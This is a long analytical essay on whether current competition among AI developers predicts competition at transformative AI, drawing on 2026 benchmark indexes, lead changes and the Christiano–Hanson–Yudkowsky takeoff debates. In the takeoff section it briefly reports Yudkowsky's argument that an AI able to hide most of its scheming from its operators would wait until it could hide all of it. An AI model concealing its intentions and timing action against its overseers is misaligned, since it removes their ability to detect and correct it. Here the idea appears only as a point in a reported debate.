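# Whether today's competition among AI developers predicts competition at transformative AI

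## The question and its terms

Competition among AI developers is the contest between a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, to build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The frontier is the level of the most capable systems at a given time. In 2026 several developers are nearly tied at the frontier, and the lead changes hands every few weeks. Some researchers expect later systems to give their owner decisive power over everyone else. If that happens, the gaps between developers at the time will matter a good deal, because one company a year ahead of the rest poses a different problem from five companies a month apart.

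Predicting competition at transformative AI from today's standings is extrapolation, because those standings arose under particular conditions. People still set the direction of AI research. Developers earn their revenue largely by selling access to their systems, which lets rivals study them. Governments mostly let the firms set the pace. *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, reports that the White House's framework for vetting frontier models before release is voluntary for now. All of these conditions could change before AI gives anyone decisive power, and some would change because AI had become so capable. For example, a system good enough to run its developer's research would end the period of human-led research.

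Three features of today's competition might or might not persist: the number of near-peer developers (those whose best systems are at most a few months apart), the time lag between them, and their behaviour. Each could change without the others. The number could fall from five to two while the remaining two stayed a month apart. Five developers could go from two weeks apart to three months apart and still count as near-peers. Behaviour could also change while the standings stayed the same. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, imagined the leading AI companies at some point "going quiet", still using public research but keeping their own discoveries secret.

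How close competitors are to one another may affect how they behave. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to model two states that must each choose between racing and pausing. In the model, the temptation to go faster by cutting corners on safety is greatest when the two states are level. So even if competitors' relative positions stayed the same, developers and governments might not show the restraint they show today once there was more to win.

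### Transformative AI and decisive power

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition goes back to Karnofsky (2016), writing for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also gives a more detailed version with three ways to qualify. A system qualifies if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives a transition on that scale, or if it could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 at roughly the cost of human workers. An AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, also qualifies if it becomes the main driver of the transition.

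Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches people at everything, and a superintelligence is one far beyond people in nearly every field. An AI that only read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments could be transformative without being either, if it sped up science enough.

Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encounter this definition misunderstand it, so an example of the scale is useful. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The first test of an atomic bomb would then come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. They think AI that can substitute for human researchers would probably bring technological change at roughly that pace.

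Many actors could have transformative AI at once, but only one can have a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the latter term in 2014. An actor has such an advantage when its superiority, in technology and otherwise, is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from this definition. As an example, Kokotajlo guesses that if the whole of Germany as it was in 1939 were sent back to 1910, it would defeat the entire world of that year about nine times in ten, though he says he is no historian.

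The threshold for a decisive strategic advantage is high and changes over time. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world may take much more than threatening to destroy it. The definition also covers only ability, so an actor might hold a decisive advantage and be too cautious or scrupulous to use it, or might try and fail.

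The advantage also does not have to be military. Forethought, a research organisation, describes a country whose economy grows faster the larger it becomes, until it produces more than 99 per cent of the world's output without attacking anyone. RAND, an American policy research institute, uses the related term "decisive economic advantage" for a state of competition in which feedback makes a leader's economic lead grow until rivals cannot restore balance.

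An outcome is unipolar if one actor ends up with overwhelming power and multipolar if several actors of comparable power remain. Today's world, with its several nuclear powers, is multipolar. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) calls the extreme unipolar case a singleton, meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that is strong enough to prevent any threat to its supremacy. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, and so would a democratic world republic. States might even form one by agreement, without anyone winning a race, to solve problems they could not solve separately.

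One developer might get far ahead of the others through automated research, which means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. For instance, a system might propose a change to its developer's training method, write the code, run the experiment and keep the change if the new model does better.

A software intelligence explosion is self-accelerating AI progress that comes from better software, without requiring more chips. Each new model finds the next improvement sooner than its predecessor did. Software already accounts for much of the progress in AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in March 2025 that the computation used in notable training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. In a software intelligence explosion, algorithms would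 improve much faster than this, and a developer would not have to wait for new chip factories.

### Time lag, capability gap and usable power

People who call one developer "ahead" of another may mean any of three quantities. The time lag is how long the follower takes to reach the level the leader has now. The capability gap is how much more the leader's systems can do than the follower's at a given time. Usable power is what the leader can make others do, or stop them from doing.

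Suppose two developers are in rival countries, one three months behind the other. Today three months of progress might produce a model that can complete somewhat longer programming tasks without help. Then research speeds up tenfold for both. The follower is still three months behind, but three months now bring as much progress as two and a half years did before, so the gap in capability between their systems is much larger. The leader's system designs better medicines, chips and aircraft than its rival's. Yet if the follower's country has nuclear missiles on submarines, and the leader's system can neither find nor stop them, the leader still cannot dictate terms to that country's government.

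A lead in ideas is easy to confuse with a lead in clock time. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a leading project could keep a lead of months or years through a period of very fast progress, and that such a lead would then be worth decades at the earlier pace. He later withdrew a central step of the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, because he had confused the two kinds of lead. As far as he could tell, none of the original argument's critics had caught the mistake.

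His illustration is two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the lag stays at three seconds. That holds if each project relies on its own discoveries. If the leader gets most of its progress from discoveries that are open to everyone, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars, so the distance grows a little and the lag in seconds shrinks a lot. Faster progress can therefore leave the time lag unchanged or nearly eliminate it, depending on how much of the progress the competitors share.

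The link between a capability gap and power is just as uncertain. Kaj Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* argues that a fairly small edge in one crucial skill, such as biological warfare, might be enough for a decisive advantage where attack is easier than defence. People disagree about whether even a wide gap would necessarily give the leader a great deal of power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the investor and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of months could be decisive, even against nuclear deterrents.

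### Firms and states

The competitors may be companies or countries, and competition can be close among companies while one country is far ahead. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal calls the present AI world bipolar, dominated by the United States and China. He also names three private American firms, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as the largest sources of innovation. If these firms stayed level with one another while every Chinese developer fell two years behind, competition among the three would be as close as before, but the United States would have a commanding lead.

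A firm's lead may also not give its country a lead if the government does not control the firm. Segal describes how the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and designated the company a supply chain risk while the armed forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. In China, he writes, there is little question that the Communist Party is in command.

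A country whose companies lead in developing AI may still be slow to put it to use. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* describes five separate races between the United States and China. American companies have a narrow lead in the race to AGI, but the United States is in a weaker position in the other four, which include bringing AI into the economy and into national security organisations.

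Knowledge also leaks through the firm's own customers. Forethought describes a scenario in which American AI systems teach workers in German factories to build new kinds of robot. American companies collect the fees, but Germany ends up with the robots and much of the knowledge of how to make them. To keep the national lead, the American government would have to ban sales that American companies are competing to make.

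An actor's size also affects whom it could dominate. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher quoted in Kokotajlo's review, finds it believable that a major power could gain a technological lead and then easily win a war, but he does not think the same of a company. Kokotajlo replies that a company would not need to fight its government if it could gain control of it through lobbying and activism backed by superior technology. Forethought considers it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the world economy. The company would need a monopoly on frontier AI, then factories and machines that multiplied very fast, with no government intervention throughout.

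Losing also means different things for companies and countries. A firm that falls behind with one model can still sell the next. Writers on competition between states often describe a contest that happens only once. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that at most one party could win, and that a state with a decisive advantage could turn an international system with no authority above states into a hierarchy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that losing would be far less frightening if AI gave no decisive strategic advantage. Growing more slowly than a neighbouring country, even for decades, is not usually called losing a race.

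### Four views and three questions

Opinion on whether today's closeness will last falls into four broad views:

- Rivals will stay close, because ideas and techniques spread and it is cheaper to copy an advance than to make one.
- Automated research will let one developer pull ahead, because whoever has it first will improve fastest.
- Money, chips and industry will decide the outcome, whatever the order of the best models today.
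- Firms and governments will change course before anyone wins, by slowing down, striking agreements or putting developers under state control.

A person can hold more than one of these views. For example, someone might expect automated research to open a wide gap between developers and also expect a government to take over the leading company as soon as it noticed the gap.

Much of the disagreement is over factual questions, such as whether automated research widens the gap between developers or speeds them all up about equally. The evidence so far comes from a period in which AI has done only part of the research.

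Another is how fast rivals catch up when the leader keeps its best systems back. A fast follower is a developer that lets others pay for advances and then copies or builds on them cheaply. It can currently use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a rival's, or start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Announcements can help it too. Forethought judges that OpenAI made its o1 reasoning model much easier to reproduce just by publishing a graph of how performance rose with computing time. Withholding a system, by using it only internally or giving it only to selected users, would cut off some of these routes but leave others open, such as spying and the movement of staff.

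The remaining question is how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a few months would be enough, even today's small lags could become dangerous once progress sped up. If it would take many years, the outcome might still be multipolar even if one developer pulled well ahead. Governments' beliefs about this also matter, whether or not they are correct, because a state that thinks a rival's short lead could be decisive has a strong reason to race, sabotage the rival or seek an agreement with it.

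## How close AI developers are to each other in 2026

Most of the evidence on how close developers are comes from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks used to test different AI models under the same rules. A single benchmark is little use for comparing models over several years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models are so close to full marks that their scores hardly differ.

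The Epoch Capabilities Index combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Not all models have been tested on the same benchmarks, so Epoch also estimates how hard each benchmark is. Suppose one model was tested only on an old benchmark and another only on a newer one. If a third model was tested on both, Epoch can use its results to estimate how much harder the newer benchmark is and put the first two models on the same scale.

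The index's units are arbitrary. Globaia, a site that charts the index, explains that Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). At that rate, one point equals nearly four weeks of progress.

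### The record of lead changes

OpenAI's GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and stayed at the top of the index for about a year. Epoch AI reports that no later model has come close to leading for that long. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the lead changed hands 17 times from then until June 2026. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

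Those 17 changes are between models, so a developer that beats its own best model adds to the count. Globaia counts only changes between companies and finds 12 up to November 2026. That is roughly one every twelve weeks since GPT-4 lost the lead, still quick but slower than the rate based on the better-known count.

Some new records beat the previous one by less than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch gives o1 a score of 142.7, with a 90 per cent range of 140.9 to 143.7. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the next model to set a record, scored 144.6 in March 2025, with a range of 142.6 to 147.3. The two ranges overlap, so Gemini may not have been the better model.

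The number of lead changes depends on how often developers release models as well as on how close they are. If two equally good developers each release one model a year, six months apart, and every new model beats the last, the lead changes twice a year. If they each release a model every month, two weeks apart, the lead changes every two weeks, although neither has gained on the other. Developers now release far more often than in 2023, which must account for some of the fall from a year to seven weeks.

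By November 2026, the top score on the index had risen from 122, for GPT-4, to 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On 26 November, the technology commentator Parekh (2026) reported in *AI: Reset to Zero* that the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic were level at about 174. The other widely used index is more informative about Google's position.

### The releases of November 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that is simpler than Epoch's. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an equally weighted average of four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The tests are mainly text-based and in English.

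At the end of October 2026 three companies were almost level on this index. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gives Google's new model 59 points, one more than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and two more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Over the next three weeks all three companies brought out something new:

| Date in 2026 | Release | Place on the Artificial Analysis index |
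|---|---|---|
| 28 October | Google announces Gemini 4 Carbon | First, with 59 points |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 | First, with 65 points |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | Second |
| 18 November | Google releases Gemini 4 Neon | Third, with 61 points |

The dates of the November releases come from TecAdmin (2026), a site for software developers, which also repeats Google's figure for Neon. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that Fable had overtaken Carbon, and Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that OpenAI was in second place. Google first offered Carbon only to organisations that defend against cyberattacks, then opened it to everyone on 10 November, one day after Anthropic released the model that displaced it.

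The lead changed once during the ten days, although three companies released flagship models. The gap between the three companies' best models grew from two points to four. OpenAI and Anthropic were tied on Epoch's index. Differences this small depend on which tests an index includes, and they are weak evidence that any of the three was ahead overall.

The companies' own announcements show different models leading on different tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a lead of 5.5 points over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at 5 per cent of the cost. It also claims more than double Fable's pass rate on a set of legal assignments. Anthropic's own figures, as TecAdmin reports them, show Fable behind Gemini 4 Carbon on AutomationBench, by 51.4 per cent to 53.9. A customer choosing a model for legal work in November could reasonably have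 picked Astra even though Fable topped the general index.

### Open-weight models and Chinese developers

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The average gap in capability was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The 8-point capability gap is larger than expected from the time lag. At the frontier's long-run average of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months. The frontier presumably rose faster than that in early 2026, or rose in jumps. A jump by the leader widens the capability gap at once, but the time lag grows gradually until a competitor catches up.

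A second calculation, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives a somewhat shorter lag. It compares each open-weight model that beat all earlier open-weight models with the first closed model to get the same score on the Artificial Analysis index. The lag peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024, when the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 matched Claude 3 Opus. By mid-2026 it was between about 2 and 3.5 months. This method measures the lag on the day a record-breaking open model appears, when the lag is shortest, so it should give a lower number than an average over time, and the two results are compatible.

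These figures also show roughly how far behind Chinese developers are, because the best open-weight models have been Chinese. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro at 54 points in April, with DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52. GPT-5.5 led at 60, and the best models from Google and Anthropic had 57. Chinese developers as a group therefore cannot be further behind than open-weight models are, and they would be closer if one of them had a better closed model.

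Four months is therefore best read as an upper limit on the average Chinese lag in early 2026, as far as these benchmarks can measure it. The distinction between open-weight and closed models has started to matter in practice. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November without releasing the weights, so a count of open-weight models misses it. TecAdmin calls it the cheapest frontier-class model of the month.

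The measured gap between American and Chinese models can also change because the tests change. In late October Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its index. According to *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, in the Czech business daily Hospodářské noviny, the new version contains many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks, which suit expensive American models, and the scores of open Chinese systems fell by tens of per cent overnight. The drop fits two explanations. The old tests may have overstated the abilities of the Chinese models, since developers can train for public tasks, or the new tests may reward something that takes a lot of computation and that many users do not need.

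### Convergence on leaderboards

Epoch and Artificial Analysis follow the top of the field, while *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) covers the whole field and examines why competitors might end up close together. Its main data come from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The votes produce a chess-style rating, in which a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64 per cent of comparisons. The dataset covers 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, and the analysis uses eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

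The paper begins with a game in which each developer decides how much to invest in each of several capabilities. A developer's payoff is its average chance of beating a rival, minus the cost of the investment. The chance that developer *i* beats rival *j* is Σₖ wₖ σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ), where θᵢₖ is how good developer *i* is at capability *k* and wₖ is the weight of that capability in the ranking. The function σ turns a difference in ability into a probability of winning, which is one half when the two developers are level.

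If all developers turn investment into capabilities in the same way, the game has a stable outcome in which they build models with identical strengths. If they differ enough, they may specialise. In one worked example, two developers are each four times as productive as the other in a different capability, and each invests only in the capability where it is stronger.

Raman and colleagues then extend the game to many rounds and prove that every gap shrinks to zero under two conditions. First, additional investment must bring smaller and smaller improvements, making it harder for the leader to advance. Second, enough of each round's improvement must go to the capabilities where developers are behind. They show that competition alone can produce the second condition if developers still have effective ways to improve the capabilities in which they lag.

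The first condition, diminishing returns, matters most for predictions about transformative AI. If AI systems that do research made further progress easier for whoever had the best system, the proof would no longer apply. In the model, developers also maximise only their payoff in the current round, so none invests now to pull away later.

The measured pattern resembles the model's. Across 12 developers with enough releases to study, a developer that trailed its best rival by 10 more points in a category gained 4.8 more points there with its next release. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12. A lagging score can rise by chance, since an unusually low score tends to be followed by a higher one, but Raman and colleagues checked for this and found that it did not explain the whole effect.

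The field also became more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap in points between the top model and the tenth fell by 53 per cent, the gap to the twentieth by 61 per cent, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66 per cent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold, so the crowding was not only a result of the leading companies each releasing more models.

Usage also became more spread out among developers. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, the effective number of developers (a count that gives more weight to those with more traffic) rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. OpenRouter carries only part of the world's AI traffic, so the trend may not hold for all customers.

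The evidence that developers have distinct strengths is weaker than the evidence that they are close together. Raman and colleagues subtract each developer's overall level to isolate its relative strengths and weaknesses. Google and Meta are relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations and relatively weak in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI and Anthropic fall into a different cluster. But only 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category stayed on the same side of the average in every quarter, and the differences shrank later in the period. Developers have kept some specialities, though fewer than a reader might expect from the paper's headline.

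The scores may also be crowded because people bring LM Arena questions that any good model now answers well. Voters would then split nearly evenly between two models even if one were much better at hard problems. The study does not rule this out, though it does say that its data cannot show that leaderboards caused the convergence.

### Who is in the leading group

OpenAI led alone in 2023, but by January 2026 it shared the lead with Anthropic and Google. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reported a near tie between the three, and the forecasting company FutureSearch, in *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, called them "effectively tied". FutureSearch placed Meta and Elon Musk's xAI behind them, describing Meta's Llama 4 as a bust and xAI's Grok 4 models as underwhelming.

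Google's place has been the least secure since then. According to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*, OpenAI and Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis index for most of 2026 until Google's Carbon came out. Tom's Hardware calls Carbon a comeback after a year of irregular releases. Parekh still described the frontier in late November as a two-horse race, but his scoreboard compares only OpenAI and Anthropic, on revenue and computing commitments as well as model scores. Leaving Google out seems premature, since Neon is four points from the top of the index.

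Meta has recovered some ground. In October, its Muse Wonder scored nine points below Carbon and one point above Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which was then less than two months old. Muse Wonder, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro all beat Carbon in the knowledge-work category, so companies that are clearly behind in average score can be ahead in a field that many customers pay for.

Whether the leading group has grown therefore depends on how close to the leader a company must be to count. The number of companies with a realistic claim to the best public model rose from one in 2023 to three at the start of 2026, and has stayed at two or three since. The group within a moderate distance of the leader has grown much more and now includes several Chinese firms. The smaller group matters more for predicting which company might build transformative AI first, while the larger one matters more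 for estimating how many companies could soon copy it.

### What public tests can and cannot measure

Saturation makes competitors look closer than they are, because a test on which every model scores 95 per cent can't measure how much better the best one is. Both indexes try to deal with this, but their methods have drawbacks. When Artificial Analysis replaced three older tests in January 2026, the best score fell from 73 to 50. Version 5 went further but rescored only the newest models, so the index no longer covered the race from 2023 onwards, and Globaia stopped using it for its chart. Epoch AI's method keeps old and new models on one scale, but it refits all the scores together whenever new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly without the model being retested.

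Developers also have an incentive to optimise for particular benchmarks, which can make their models seem more capable than they are. Epoch acknowledges this problem and mentions some evidence of it among open-weight models. If the problem is worse among those models, their true lag is longer than four months. Developers may also publish only their flattering results, but Epoch limits this problem by running tests itself and by using independent leaderboards, which report scores whether or not they are flattering.

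A model's public score can partly reflect its safety filters. When Fable 5.2 blocks a risky request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model answers instead. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that such blocks are about 55 per cent rarer than with Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 scored 16 points higher than Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index. Some of that rise might come from fewer substitutions, in which case Anthropic's underlying technology advanced less in the ten weeks between the two versions than the index implies.

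The record since early 2024 makes it unlikely that any company was a year ahead of all the others in public models. The longest lead in that period lasted just over three months, and several independent measures show that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were close in 2026. The errors in the scores are also small compared with a year's progress. But the record covers only models that outsiders can test.

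Some of the best models are difficult or impossible for outsiders to use. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5 first by four points but noted that it was unavailable at the time. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Fable 5.2 without the restrictions on risky requests, and Anthropic gives it only to organisations it has vetted.

Developers also have systems they have not announced. In November OpenAI published measurements of how well its models predict text, including one model it had not released. The measure is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better. Parekh estimates from OpenAI's chart that GPT-6 Astra, the September flagship, scored about 0.78, GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest public model, about 0.76, and the unreleased model near 0.73. By this measure, the unreleased model was further ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra than GPT-6.2 Astra was ahead of GPT-6 Astra. However,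 each company measures perplexity on its own data, so these figures cannot be used to tell whether Anthropic or Google had an equally good or better model in November.

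## The view that rivals will stay close

Today's rankings might reflect temporary conditions, so anyone who expects developers to stay close needs an argument that doesn't depend on them. Paul Christiano gave the best-known such argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), an essay about how suddenly powerful AI will arrive.

### Weaker systems come first

Christiano claims that a crude version of a technology usually comes before a good one because it is easier to build, and that a crude version of AGI would change the world almost as much as a good one. He concludes that before anyone has an AI with overwhelming power, someone will have a slightly weaker AI with nearly as much power, so the strongest system will arrive in a world that weaker ones have already transformed.

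Christiano expects that by then other actors would own AGI nearly as good as the leader's. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of notes on a personal wiki, suggests why this would prevent a takeover. The runners-up could fight back fairly effectively with the systems they had, and would soon reach the leader's current level, even if the leader had advanced further by then. The leader's advantage depends on how its AGI compares with everyone else's systems. Christiano thinks even a fairly limited AGI would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage in 2018, when nobody else had anything like it.

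He calls his forecast a "slow takeoff", meaning that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Even in this "slow" takeoff, the economy would grow by about 19 per cent a year during those four years, compared with about 3 per cent now.

Gradual acceleration would keep rivals close because a given lag produces a smaller gap when growth is slower. Suppose two countries' economies follow the same path four months apart, which is about the average lag Epoch AI measured for open-weight models in early 2026. The leader's economy is 6 per cent larger than the follower's when output doubles every four years, and 26 per cent larger when it doubles every year. Christiano describes the fast takeoff he rejects as a jump to growth of 3,000 per cent a year. At that rate, the leader's economy would be three times as large as the follower's.

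Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay at length. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a sudden takeoff, accepts that weaker systems will come first but denies that they must have nearly the same impact. He argues that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the brain machinery that humans have but have not got 10 per cent of the way to the Moon. Similarly, he argues, an AI able to hide only 95 per cent of its scheming from its operators would wait to act until it could hide all of it. His third example is the first nuclear reactor, which produced hardly any power an hour before it went critical, though it was almost critical by then.

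Christiano answers the comparison with chimpanzees by arguing that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science or building things, while developers will try to make every AI system as useful as they can. He admits that nuclear weapons are the biggest exception to his rule, but thinks there was much more reason to expect a jump with nuclear weapons than there is with AI.

Since early 2024, there has always been a public model slightly weaker than the best one, often from another company. This supports Christiano's first claim. It is much weaker evidence about his second claim, because it is based on benchmark tests, and Yudkowsky's objection concerns what a model's owner could do in the world.

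The existence of weaker systems also doesn't mean that rivals will own them. The slightly weaker system could be the leader's own previous model, kept inside the company. Progress would then be perfectly gradual, but everyone else could still be far behind. Christiano therefore needs a separate reason to think that advances will reach rivals.

### Many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson offered such a reason in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued over whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives this as a reason Hanson's position now seems less relevant, since machine learning has progressed much faster than brain uploading. It presents Christiano as Hanson's successor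 on the gradualist side. But Hanson's argument about innovation does not depend on uploads.

Hanson asks readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that can be used to improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. The closest real example he knows of is the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up having displaced little.

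Hanson doubts that Engelbart failed because he lacked a few key ideas. He thinks that even a trip to the future to see modern software would not have helped Engelbart much, because a useful tool also requires thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use such tools. If most of a team's improvements have to come from the economy around it, the team cannot get far ahead of that economy.

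Modern AI partly fits this description. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways rather than a few big ones. But both models rest on one fairly simple idea, the transformer architecture, and much of the difference between them came from using far more computation.

Automated research could also weaken Hanson's argument even if he is right about small insights. A developer running a million copies of an AI researcher would have a large community of tool builders inside one company. But if it kept its systems to itself, it would have few users and would miss what it could only learn from customers. This would matter less if the improvements that speed up AI research come from experiments rather than customers, which seems more likely because the developer would itself be the main user of an AI researcher.

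Yudkowsky argues that Engelbart failed because his tools did not help people enough in making better tools, since a better mouse does not make its designer much better at designing mice. An AI that is better at AI research, however, can immediately start work on its own successor.

### The causes of today's closeness

Hanson also lists 15 factors that affect how far the best competitor in an industry beats the rest. Gaps tend to be smaller if information leaks or if competitors share standards, need inputs from one another, or own shares in one another. They tend to be larger if past winners find it easier to win again or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. He thinks leakier information is the main reason that many groups prospered from farming and industry, whereas our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth. Yudkowsky accepted every factor, so the list is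 useful for examining why AI developers are close now and whether they would stay close once AI did the research.

Leading developers depend on the same few companies to design and make advanced chips. A supplier gains from selling to all of them, so no developer can easily lock the others out. Automated research would make this shared access more important at first, because automated researchers run on chips, and two developers with similar numbers of chips could run similar numbers of researchers. Shared supply would keep rivals close as long as suppliers kept selling to everyone and the followers could afford to buy. This would end if the leader's AI designed much better chips and the leader kept them for itself.

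**Published methods.** Followers stay close partly because they can read about many of the techniques that the leader uses. Automated research would probably remove this cause before the others. *Against racing to AGI* notes that a race encourages developers to keep important ideas secret so that competitors cannot copy them. Human researchers also press their employers to let them publish, because publishing builds their reputations, and AI researchers would not. Followers could still use everything already published, but it would become less valuable as the leader moved beyond it.

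Staff who change employers take knowledge with them, even when they take no documents. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count the flow of talent between leading companies and countries as evidence that no true race is under way yet, since they would expect much less movement in a true race. Automation would further reduce the knowledge that staff carry to rivals, because the newest discoveries might be in the records of AI systems and no employee might understand them all. Someone who had helped set up the automated research could still tell a rival how to do the same, so staff moves would probably matter most in the early months of automation.

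Some investors fund more than one contender. Google, for example, develops its own models and has also invested in Anthropic. Hanson points out that companies with large stakes in one another mind less if another wins, so they share more information but also tolerate bigger gaps. An investor with shares in both the leader and a follower might keep funding the follower as a hedge, or might put all its money into the leader. Backing only the leader would become more attractive if automated research visibly widened the gap.

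Governments may be more patient backers, because they want suppliers they can trust even at a higher cost. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, thinks the AI industry may become multipolar partly for this reason, with defence spending helping smaller countries build competitive industries. Governments would probably still want trusted suppliers after AI research is automated, and might want them more. But the forecast is about markets and the spread of AI products, and Chatham House still puts the United States and China firmly ahead at the frontier. A country could have a healthy AI industry and still be unable to resist whoever led at the frontier.

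**Copying is easier than discovering.** A follower knows which approaches worked and can skip the failures. This would still be true if AIs did the research, because an AI given a rival's discovery would not have to make it itself. Of the five causes, this one is the most likely to outlast human-led research, provided that the follower can get something to copy.

### Why catching up may be easier than leading

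Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the difference between copying and discovering to argue that large leads are hard to establish. They take the argument from Brundage and Werner, who point to diminishing returns on computing power and data. If each equal step in capability requires ten times as much computation as the last, a developer that uses ten times as much computation as its rival is only one step ahead. The rival can shorten even that lead by distilling the leader's model.

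Being one step ahead might not be worth much. If AI capability rises through numbered levels, a developer at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. To dominate its rivals, the leader would have to take many steps while they stood still, and they would have other ways to stop it from getting so far ahead, such as stealing its models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI companies' security is currently too weak to keep a determined state from stealing a model outright.

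Those who expect rivals to stay close do not claim to have settled the matter. Returns on computing power and data diminish, but returns on better algorithms might not. In a software intelligence explosion, a substantial lead could open quickly unless improvements soon became harder to find. The convergence proof by Raman and colleagues also depends on diminishing returns.

### The fast-follower argument

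Parker Whitfill has argued that a rival could benefit from self-improving AI without having built it. He was responding to people who treat such AI as a way to win, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has suggested that it could entrench America's lead over China. Whitfill's example uses OpenAI's model names as placeholders:

1. OpenAI trains GPT-6, which then does the research needed to train GPT-7.
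2. GPT-7 in turn trains GPT-8, and OpenAI offers GPT-8 to customers.
3. A rival that has trained neither GPT-7 nor GPT-8 gets access to GPT-8.
4. The rival uses GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and takes the lead, having spent far less on research than OpenAI.

The conclusion is slightly too strong, because OpenAI gets GPT-8 before any customer does and could start on GPT-9 first. The rival would overtake only if OpenAI waited, ran short of money or used GPT-8 less well than the rival did. If both worked equally fast, the rival would trail by however long OpenAI kept GPT-8 to itself. That is still enough to support the view that rivals will stay close, because the lag would no longer depend on how many generations of research the rival had missed.

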